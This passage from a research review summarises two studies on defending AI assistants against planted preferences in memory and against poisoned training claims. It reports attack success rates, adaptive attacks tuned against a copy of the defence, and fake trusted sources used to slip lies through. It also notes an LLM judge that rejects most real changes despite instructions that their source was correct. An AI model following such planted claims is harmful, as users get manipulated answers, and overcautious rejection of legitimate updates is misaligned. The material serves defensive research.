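| 20% of labels wrong | 28.9% | 27.5% |
| Preferences change and later return | 24.8% | 25.2% |

The record made results slightly worse in three of the four conditions, including the stable one, so the decline was not specific to drift or noise. The paper doesn't test deliberately false corrections.

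### A change of mind or a planted preference

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested honest change, honest noise and poisoning in the same benchmark, which hardly any earlier study had done. It covered assistants that remember a user's preferences between conversations. For example, an assistant might know that an engineer likes detailed explanations, then read that the engineer now wants short summaries without code. The engineer may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking after a long answer. Or an attacker may have put that statement into a document the assistant was reading.

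CAPTURE checks the user's preference history and picks one of six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't affect answers, and the system deletes it after about two weeks unless further evidence supports it. Different kinds of preference also lose weight at different rates. At the basic settings, after a week without confirmation, a stable preference keeps 93% of its weight, one tied to a project keeps 50%, and one tied to a single session keeps 3%.

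The table compares it with three other methods on 480 test conversations. "Noise" here means sarcasm, typos and weak evidence that the assistant wrongly stored as a new preference.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Real changes followed | Noise stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Trust only what arrives from the user | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
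| Learn from the same examples, with a simpler memory | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

A rule that trusts only the user fails when the user pastes an attacker's text into the conversation. Such attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against that rule and 17.5% against CAPTURE. Most of CAPTURE's advantage over the two simple rules came from training on labelled examples of each case, since the third method had the same examples and performed nearly as well.

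CAPTURE's security advantage disappeared when attackers adapted. By using a copy of CAPTURE to choose the best wording, they succeeded against it 24.7% of the time, compared with 22.1% against the rule that trusts only the user. This difference could be due to chance. CAPTURE still followed more real changes than that rule did.

Hossain and colleagues also proved a limit for any rule that looks only at where a claim came from and how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference:

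share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *δ* measures how much real changes and attacks differ on those two signs when the attacker imitates real changes as closely as possible. If *δ* is 0.1, a rule that accepts only 20% of planted claims must reject at least 70% of real changes. Asking the user avoids this limit because it adds new information. CAPTURE asks at most once in every twelve interactions.

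Asking the user a question helps only if the user answers honestly. In this benchmark the user is always honest, and the attacker can only plant text for the assistant to read. A spammer who owns the account would confirm the false preference. Language models wrote the test conversations, and the attacks changed an assistant's stored memory, not the model itself.

### Checking claims before training on them

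Metales and Grabenheinrich tested filters for a model that learns facts permanently from its users. The filters check whether a claim is acceptable, not why somebody made it, so a sincere misconception and a lie with the same wording would get the same result. The researchers fed small language models a stream of true facts about invented people, false claims, and real changes to facts the models had already learned. Excluding those changes, false claims made up 30% of the stream.

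Some training methods select the examples that are most surprising to the model, on the theory that it has the most to learn from them. This worked badly here because false claims about familiar facts are always surprising, and a model trained this way learned 99% to 100% of them.

One filter uses that surprise as a warning. It compares the claim with the answer that the original model would have given:

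*g* = *s*(claim) − *s*(model's own answer)

where *s* is the loss, −ln *p*, averaged over the tokens. The filter holds back a claim if *g* is at least 6, which makes it about 400 times less likely per token than the model's own answer. This separated lies about familiar facts from new truths fairly well, with an AUC of up to 0.83. But it could hardly separate those lies from real changes to familiar facts. The AUC was 0.53, and the filter held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the changes.

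Language models used as judges also tended to reject real changes. One of them, phi4, accepted only 5.9% of the lies about familiar facts, but it accepted only 30% of the real changes that came with a trusted source, even though its instructions said the source was correct.

Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore let a contradictory claim through if a trusted source supported it. The table shows the results with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time and with sources for half of the claims.

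| Filter | Real changes learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 44 |
| Judge and surprise filter | 24% | 32 |
| Judge, surprise filter and trusted sources | 62% | 24 |

The last filter let in the fewest lies, but it depends on sources that an attacker can't fake. When the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about familiar facts, the number of lies that got in rose to 65 per 1,000, compared with 41 for the judge alone in the same runs. When 30% of the sourced changes came with an honest but outdated source, no extra lies got in, but the share of real changes learned fell from 63% to 48%.
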